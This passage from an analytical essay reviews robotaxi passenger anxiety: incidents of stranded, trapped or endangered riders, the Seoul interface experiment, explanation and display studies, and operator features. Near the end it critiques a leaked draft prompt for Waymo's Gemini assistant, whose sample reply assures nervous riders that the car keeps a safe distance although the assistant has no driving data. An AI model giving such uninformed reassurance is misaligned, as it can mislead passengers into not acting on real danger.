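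FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) quotes a passenger whose car stopped just after turning a corner. The screen showed a request to stay in the car with the seat belt fastened and a promise that staff would arrive in five minutes. Nobody had come after ten minutes, so the passenger pressed the SOS button. An agent answered within seconds, offered a refund and said the passenger could leave. The door opened normally, and the passenger walked away.

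One evening, a car carrying a 26-year-old livestreamer identified only as Luka stopped on an expressway, the Insurance Journal (2026) reported. He called customer service more than a dozen times over 30 minutes before he got through, and they asked him to stay in the car. He couldn't get out safely because of the traffic. After an hour he called the police, who arranged for someone to drive the car to a place where he could get out safely.

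In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Wang (2026) interviewed a passenger named Lu who spent nearly two hours in a car on an elevated ring road. He could open the doors but stayed inside because of the heavy traffic, and the app kept showing the trip as active. Lu told reporters that trucks were speeding past on both sides and that he "was terrified", according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. Apollo Go offered him two free rides and two 20-yuan vouchers.

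The passenger who walked away and Lu both had working doors, but the road outside and whether anyone answered the phone made the difference between a nuisance and two frightening hours. A questionnaire item such as "the navigation system stops responding" includes neither detail, so raters have to imagine both.

Help may also be hardest to get when many cars run into trouble at the same time. When the power failed in part of San Francisco in December 2025, the traffic lights went out and Waymo's cars sent remote staff requests for guidance. A Waymo lawyer quoted in Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026) said the requests quickly overwhelmed the staff.

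Other passengers have been in a car that wouldn't stop. In May 2026, Elliot Slade and his fiancé were riding a Waymo back to San Francisco on Highway 101 when it reached a construction zone. "It went through the cones and then sped up straight away," he told ABC7 (*California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*, 2026). A highway patrol car followed, with someone shouting at the Waymo to stop. The Waymo eventually left the freeway and drove into a residential neighbourhood. Slade could see the signs, cones and police, but by his account he had no influence over what happened. Waymo recalled the software on almost 4,000 cars and restricted its use of freeways.

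Mike Johns was on his second Waymo ride when the car began circling a car park. He told Fortune (2025) that he thought at first a friend was playing a prank on him. He could film the car and talk to a support agent, but it kept circling while they spoke.

Passengers can also feel trapped even when the doors would open. IBTimes UK's *Passengers Say They Were Trapped In Driverless Taxi Stopped Mid-Street* reports that some riders said they couldn't get out of a Waymo stopped in the middle of a street, and that the company replied they could have left safely at any time. Even if Waymo was right, passengers who don't know how to open the doors are little better off than if the doors were locked, and the contradictory instructions that Deng and He found make such confusion easy to believe.

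### What other people do to the car

In January 2026, a man in San Francisco attacked a Waymo carrying Doug Fulop and two other people. He tried to open the locked doors and said he wanted to kill them. The passengers could call emergency services and Waymo's support line, but they couldn't take the wheel, and getting out didn't seem safe. The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026) reports that support staff refused to direct the car away while someone was standing nearby. After about six minutes, bystanders distracted the man, he moved off, and the car drove away.

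Two other riders in San Francisco have described milder versions of this. In an earlier case reported by KQED, two men blocked a woman's car at a red light and demanded her phone number. After they moved, the car stayed where it was until she pressed the support button. Another rider, quoted by Gazetteer SF, felt "a bit helpless without a driver that could have just floored the gas". The outlet found no reports of a violent assault on a robotaxi passenger or of a robbery.

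The caution that reassured passengers in Guangzhou also made these situations possible, because a car that always gives way to pedestrians will also wait for one who means harm. Passengers without a driver can't be harassed by one, but they also have no driver to get them away from a threat outside. People are less likely to think about losing that help before they have needed it.

### Which worries come with riding

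Neither study had people rate their worries both before and after a first ride. Deng and He asked interviewees about their earlier concerns, nervous moments and whether their opinions had changed, but they report only examples, not counts. The evidence therefore shows, at most, which worries riders mention that people who have never ridden seldom do.

People fear crashes and technical faults before they ever ride. The raters in Seoul readily imagined a pedestrian jumping out, and Americans who have never used a robotaxi list malfunctions among its disadvantages. Riders add problems that depend on knowing how the car behaves, such as two robotaxis blocking each other, an SOS button nobody can find, or a stranger holding the car in place by standing in front of it. The worry about being stranded also becomes more specific. Someone who has never ridden may imagine a breakdown, but probably not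 one in the middle lane with doors that open onto fast traffic.

A ride can also make passengers worry about situations they didn't encounter. In Guangzhou, passengers wondered aloud how the car would behave in a construction zone, in rush-hour congestion or when surrounded by other vehicles. Slade's ride shows that the concern about construction zones was reasonable.

Some worries fade even though the danger remains. The interviewee who grew more at ease after rides without problems had taken over 100 trips in Wuhan and had stopped worrying about the car losing power or signal. About five months later, Apollo Go's cars stopped all over the city, and staff told at least one passenger that the network had failed. His calm was reasonable given his own rides, but he could learn little from them about a failure that affects a whole fleet once in several years. Another rider in Wuhan had wanted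 a physical emergency button in case a network problem kept her from calling for help. FintecDaily reported that, as of September, Apollo Go had returned to some outer districts of the city without publishing the cause of the stoppage.

After a bad experience, people tend to avoid whatever went wrong. One interviewee's robotaxi and another blocked each other at a turn for ten to twenty minutes. He said he wouldn't choose a robotaxi in heavy traffic because he was afraid it might get stuck. Deng and He don't connect the two remarks, but the delay probably explains the fear. Fulop avoided riding at night after the attack. Slade has taken one Waymo since the construction zone and doesn't want another. He said getting into it was "kind of freaky". One bad ride may therefore outweigh many quiet ones, as Rachman and Bichard expected for fear in general. But journalists seek out the riders who were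 most shaken, so these cases may not be typical.

### What these accounts can't show about frequency

Deng and He stopped recruiting when new interviews no longer produced new themes. That is a sensible way to find the kinds of worry people have, but it shows little about how common each one is. They don't report how many of the 18 felt uneasy and how many felt safer than with a human driver. All the interviewees were under 30 and had ridden in the previous six months, so the study left out anyone who had been frightened into giving up robotaxis before then.

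The researchers recorded one panic in 22 rides of their own, a sample so small that the true rate could be anywhere from about one ride in 900 to more than one in five.

News reports are even less suited to counting, because they leave out uneventful trips and can cover the same dramatic one several times. Luka and Lu, for example, may be the same man. Both were stranded for nearly two hours on a fast road in Wuhan that evening and had trouble reaching customer service, although the two accounts differ on how the car got off the road. Counting newspaper stories could therefore count one stranded passenger twice, and it would miss those who never spoke to a reporter.

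ABC7 reported seven construction-zone failures on Bay Area roads in a single day in May. Waymo averaged about 51,000 driverless rides a day in California in September, and at that volume seven failures would be roughly one per 7,300 rides. The true share that day was probably higher, because the Bay Area has only some of the state's rides and Waymo presumably carried fewer people in May. But that day was probably unusually bad, and some of the cars may have been empty.

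Operators could replace such guesses with data. They presumably know how many rides include a call to support, how long passengers wait for an answer, and how often a car stops in a live traffic lane with someone inside. If operators published the waiting times, along with the number of calls and stops per 100,000 rides, nervous customers would learn more than they can from these interviews and news stories.

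## Interfaces and preparation that reduce anxiety

Riders of commercial robotaxis often can't tell what the car has detected and can do little if it has missed something. Passengers in the first Seoul test made both complaints, so Yoo and colleagues added seven functions to the passenger interface and ran a second test on the same route. One person took a pilot ride and six took part in the main test.

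### The seven functions

Afterwards the riders rated how much each function helped to relieve anxiety, from 1 to 7.

| Function | What it did | Worries behind it | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed choice | Switched between fast, default and safe driving | Speed, turns, alleys, having no control | 5 or more |
| Voice guidance | Announced hazards and answered questions | Cut-ins, pedestrians, parked vehicles, faults | 5 or more |
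| Emergency stop | Stopped the car until the passenger pressed again | Abnormal behaviour, having no control | 5 or more |
| Direction display | Showed the next turn as an animation | Turns, lack of information | 5 or more |
| Horn | Let the passenger warn people outside | Reckless drivers, pedestrians, alleys | 4 to 5 |
| 360° camera | Showed a live view around the car | Alleys, pedestrians, lack of information | 4 to 5 |
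| Sleep mode | Woke the passenger shortly before arrival | Anxiety in general | 4 to 5 |

The speed setting also changed how closely the car followed other vehicles, so a passenger who wanted to arrive sooner had to accept a smaller gap. The safe mode had a top speed of 30 km/h and a gap of 4 to 7 metres, with hardly any lane changes. The default mode had a top speed of 50 km/h and a gap of 3 to 5 metres, and the fast mode 60 km/h and 1 to 3 metres. At 50 km/h, a 5-metre gap is a headway of 0.36 seconds, while most participants in the self-driving simulator wanted at least 1.5 seconds. The hidden driver can only have kept such gaps in slow traffic, since 5 metres gives a 1.5-second headway at 12 km/h.

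People controlled what the voice said. When passengers asked a question, such as why the car had stopped, a researcher in the control centre typed the answer and a speech program read it aloud. For hazards, the hidden driver could send ready-made lines from an app, such as "The robo-taxi has recognized pedestrians. Rest assured."

The camera did worst. One rider called its images "complex and dizzying", and another could not work out what it was showing, although a third liked being able to look around. It was meant to help passengers like those in the first test who heard an ambulance behind them and had to turn around to find it. The horn sounded with a delay and was not among the functions that relieved anxiety most, but riders ranked it second when asked what a robotaxi needs. One rider pointed out that sleep mode is no use to somebody who is anxious.

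### What seven riders can support

The seven riders pressed the clicker 18 times, or about 2.6 times each, compared with six or seven times each in the first test. Yoo and colleagues note that 15 of the 26 earlier causes of anxiety did not come up again. In this smaller group, about eight of the 26 would have drawn no clicks by chance even if the new riders had been as likely as the old ones to click for each cause.

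The most striking absence is illegal parking, which led 11 of the 21 riders in the first test to click but none of the seven in the second. If riders in both tests had been equally likely to click because of it, there would be about a 1 in 180 chance that none of the seven did. The voice had an announcement for illegally parked vehicles, and one rider praised announcements of this kind. But another complained in the interview that the car "simply stopped" when it met such vehicles, so illegal parking still bothered at least one person who did not click.

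Riders in the second test also had four displays and a set of buttons to occupy them, which may have led them to click less without being any calmer. The moments they did click for were no milder, averaging about 3.9 out of 7 based on the published totals, compared with about 3.6 in the first test.

In Yoo and colleagues' data, anxiety fell for five of the seven repeated causes and rose for alleys and sudden stops. They report alleys as the only exception, but the mean for sudden stops rose from 1.50 to 3.75, which their table prints as a fall of 2.25. Four of the falls (left turns, inflexible driving, pedestrians and slow driving) each rest on a single click in the second test, and the fifth, for cut-ins, was 0.05 points. The rise for alleys, from 4.79 to 5.20, is no more reliable because it comes from three riders.

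Distance to other vehicles was a new cause, with three clicks from two riders and a mean of 4.83. One of them would have told an ordinary taxi driver that the car was too close. Seoul riders gave a close vehicle ahead a lower score than non-riders did, but here two riders minded closeness during the ride. The fast mode could have contributed, though Yoo and colleagues don't report which mode the car was in. The other new cause was an obstacle on the road, a flock of pigeons. The rider who clicked suggested that a voice message confirming the car had recognized the pigeons would have helped.

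Riders in the second test were more satisfied with the service and more willing to use it again than riders in the first. But they were different people who weren't randomly assigned to the better-equipped car, and they got all seven functions at once, so the comparison can't show which functions helped, or whether any did. The helpfulness ratings are also weak evidence, because 4 was the middle of the scale, labelled "normal", and with seven raters the margin of error is probably more than a point either way. The test does show that people could use most of these functions in real traffic and liked several of them, which is a good reason to test the functions separately, with more riders and a comparison car without them.

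### Explanations and displays

Later experiments tested one part of the interface at a time. In *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (2023), Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues at Oxford had 39 people take two simulated rides of four to six minutes in a virtual-reality headset. On one ride, the car explained itself vaguely, for instance saying it was stopping because of a traffic sign when it had reached a red light. On the other, it gave exact reasons, and its one error in 22 explanations was mistaking a car for a van.

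| Rating (1–7) | Vague explanations | Exact explanations | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 0.42 |
| Perceived safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 0.87 |
| Wish to take over the driving | 2.79 | 3.31 | 0.04 |

Exact explanations did not significantly change participants' anxiety but made them want to take over more, although they had no way to do so. Omeiza and colleagues suggest that detail lets passengers judge the car's decisions and disagree with them. One participant wanted control because they would have made some decisions differently. The two rides also followed different routes, so traffic could explain part of the difference.

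Omeiza and colleagues conclude that both kinds of explanation reduce anxiety, but they included no ride without explanations for comparison, so their conclusion rests on participants' comments and earlier research. Several participants called the explanations reassuring, and some found the vague ones confusing.

In real driverless taxis in Guangzhou, Xie and colleagues covered the display of the car's planned path on one of each rider's two trips. The display had no significant effect on trust (p = 0.3) or on how predictable the car seemed (p = 0.6). The study was small and did not measure anxiety. Xie and colleagues also note that the screen showed where the car was going but not why. Riders watched documentaries with the path at the edge of the same screen, and an experimenter reminded them to go back to the video if they got distracted. Many real passengers look at their phones, so this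 may be a fair test of a display that people mostly ignore, but it is a poor test of how the display affects a nervous passenger who is checking it.

Visual cues did reduce anxiety in an experiment where people had nothing else to look at. In *Can Visual Information Reduce Anxiety During Autonomous Driving?*, Harada, Yoshitake and Shino studied small self-driving vehicles such as electric wheelchairs. Nine people in their early twenties sat in a simulator while the vehicle moved through a crowd at 0.7 metres per second. The researchers added one of three cues: a line marking the path ahead, a leading vehicle to follow, or an egg-shaped zone that grew with speed. Participants rated their anxiety after each version. The line and the leading vehicle lowered it significantly. The egg-shaped zone did not, apparently because people found it hard to interpret.

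Harada and colleagues had first tracked the eyes of three men on the same ride. One was afraid of a pedestrian and kept staring at that person. With the cues, he looked more at the ground where the cues appeared and felt anxious for less of the time. Another was anxious when the vehicle swerved and looked around for the reason, but he did so less when a cue showed him what was coming. The cues therefore seem to have worked both by making the movement predictable and by drawing attention away from the feared person. Three people are too few to settle this, but the eye movements of the nine were consistent with it.

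Deng and He review two other experiments on passenger interfaces. In one, by Gu and colleagues, detailed text explanations helped keep passengers' sense of safety stable during incidents. In the other, by Brandt and colleagues, trust in a virtual robotaxi rose as the interface went from text to text with sound, and then to a human avatar. An avatar gives passengers no extra information about the road, so the added trust can't have come from knowing more about the danger.

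### Three remedies and how each would work

**Showing what the car has detected** can reduce uncertainty. A passenger who sees a pedestrian step out can learn from a voice or screen whether the car has noticed. This should reduce fear by making a collision seem less likely, especially with hazards the passenger has already seen, such as jaywalkers and parked vans. The information has to be right, because people who watched a simulated car give wrong explanations lost confidence in its driving, even though it drove just as well.

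A stop button addresses the passenger's loss of control, and it may calm even a passenger who never presses it. The good rating for the emergency stop fits this, although Yoo and colleagues don't report how many riders used it. Such controls reassure passengers only as long as they believe the controls work. During the Wuhan outage in March 2026, a passenger named Lu filmed his repeated calls to the number on the rear screen, and the system cut off each one, according to City News Service. He eventually got through on a different number. A button that fails in an emergency is probably worse than no button, because the passenger has been counting on it.

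Describing failures before the first ride changes how a passenger interprets a fault. In the Ulm simulator, people who had learned why the car might stop lost almost no trust when it did. One of the Seoul riders expected anxiety to fall if passengers heard beforehand about specific situations and how to respond. This preparation can't do much to reduce anxiety in everyday traffic, and its effect may not last. Drivers using adaptive cruise control tended to forget limitations they had read about but never encountered, and most robotaxi passengers will never experience a serious failure. A short reminder when something goes wrong could work better than a long video before the first trip.

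The remedies can also interfere with one another. In the Oxford simulator, more detailed explanations increased passengers' desire to take over, so a car that explains everything but offers no way to respond might frustrate some passengers more than one that explains less. An experiment could test this by giving some passengers explanations, some a stop button, some both and some neither, then measuring their anxiety during the same staged hazards. With 30 people in each group, it would miss small effects, but it could show whether the button reduces anxiety more for people who also get explanations.

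### What operators offer in 2026

Waymo offers some of what the Seoul team tried. According to Waymo's help page *In-car features*, riders start the trip from the screen or the app, can contact support at any time, and can tap "Pull over" to end the ride early. The car then looks for a safe place to stop. Riders may not use the driving controls. Pulling over this way is slower than the Seoul emergency stop, which was supposed to halt the car on demand. But it is safer on a fast road, where an instant stop would create the danger that stranded passengers in Wuhan feared.

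In the summer, Waymo introduced a new interface for its purpose-built Ojai vehicles. *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026) describes three screens that adapt to where people are sitting, and a Calm Mode that dims the screen and shows only minimal trip information. Calm Mode may suit regular riders who relax by not looking at the screen, but a nervous first-timer might want to see more information.

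The Ojai also has a voice assistant based on Google's Gemini model. Riders can ask it to change the temperature or request a pullover, but it can't otherwise affect the car's movement or route. Waymo says the assistant has no access to real-time driving data, so it can't tell a rider whether the car has detected a cyclist, which was the purpose of the Seoul voice.

In China, riders can follow the route and remaining time on the screen, give voice commands and call customer support. Pony.ai and WeRide also display the car's planned path, according to Xie and colleagues. Tesla's Cybercab has a single touchscreen, half control panel and half camera view, according to TechSpot's *Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals* (2026). The Seoul riders' trouble with their camera display suggests that raw camera images may not reassure people much.

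Waymo's listed features include neither a choice of speed nor a sleep mode. Passengers sleep anyway, and The Star reported in July that dozing riders had set off emergency calls. The Seoul team used little more than a recorded voice to build an alarm that sounds near the destination, and a similar alarm might prevent some of these calls.

Waymo's help pages also describe failures in advance. If a ride stops unexpectedly, Waymo tells passengers to stay in the car with their seat belts fastened and wait for support to contact them. If the company sends someone, the screen shows that person's name and picture and their vehicle's location on a map. This answers the questions stranded passengers ask, but only people who look for the page will know it beforehand. Waymo's *Contact Support* advises riders who can't get through to keep their phones handy so that the company can call them. This fallback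 is weakest when many cars stop together, as in San Francisco's power cut.

### Calm without safety

When the Seoul car announced that passengers could rest assured, its hidden driver had seen the pedestrians, so the announcement was about as reliable as an attentive taxi driver's. In a real robotaxi, the announcement would depend on the car's own detection system, which can't announce a pedestrian it has missed. After a few rides with accurate announcements, a passenger could start to take silence as a sign that the road is clear.

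Words can also reassure people even when they contain no useful information. Omeiza and colleagues cite an experiment in which empty, placebo explanations had positive effects on people, and the avatar in the virtual robotaxi may have worked similarly. An operator could therefore lower passengers' anxiety scores without making the car safer or telling them anything true about the traffic.

Draft instructions for Waymo's assistant turned up in the code of the company's app in December 2025, before any release (Dataconomy, 2025). The full text is in wongmjane, *Waymo Is Working on a Gemini AI Assistant. Here's the System Prompt*. The instructions forbid the assistant to explain or comment on what the car is doing at that moment. If a nervous rider remarks "That seems close", the sample reply acknowledges the feeling, then assures the rider that the car sees all around itself and keeps a safe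 distance.

An assistant without driving data would have to give that answer whether the gap was three metres or thirty centimetres. The ban is sensible because a chatbot that guessed at the cause of a swerve could easily be wrong, and wrong explanations damage confidence. But the assistant could tell riders that it can't see the road and point them to the pullover button. A Waymo spokesperson said at the time that features under development might never reach riders, and it isn't known whether the released assistant follows these instructions.

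Soothing a passenger who can't steer is usually harmless, because most rides are uneventful and the fear does the passenger no good. It can be harmful when the passenger has noticed something that the car has not. One of the first Seoul riders wanted a way to stop the car safely in that situation, but a rider who has just heard that everything is fine may hesitate to press a stop button. A passenger in a stopped car may also take longer to call for help if the screen promises that staff are coming. The Republic reported that one passenger in Wuhan pressed the SOS button only after the promised staff had failed to appear.

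Directing passengers' eyes away from danger raises the same problem, although it made a simulated wheelchair ride more pleasant. It would do no harm in a vehicle that always avoids people, but in one that sometimes fails to, a passenger who might have pressed stop may not see the danger.

None of these experiments measured whether reassured passengers are slower to act when they should. On a closed track, researchers could give all passengers a stop button and have the car approach a soft obstacle without slowing until the last moment. Half would hear "rest assured" beforehand, and half would hear nothing. If the reassured group reported less anxiety but pressed the button later, the reassurance would have a drawback that comfort questionnaires can't measure.
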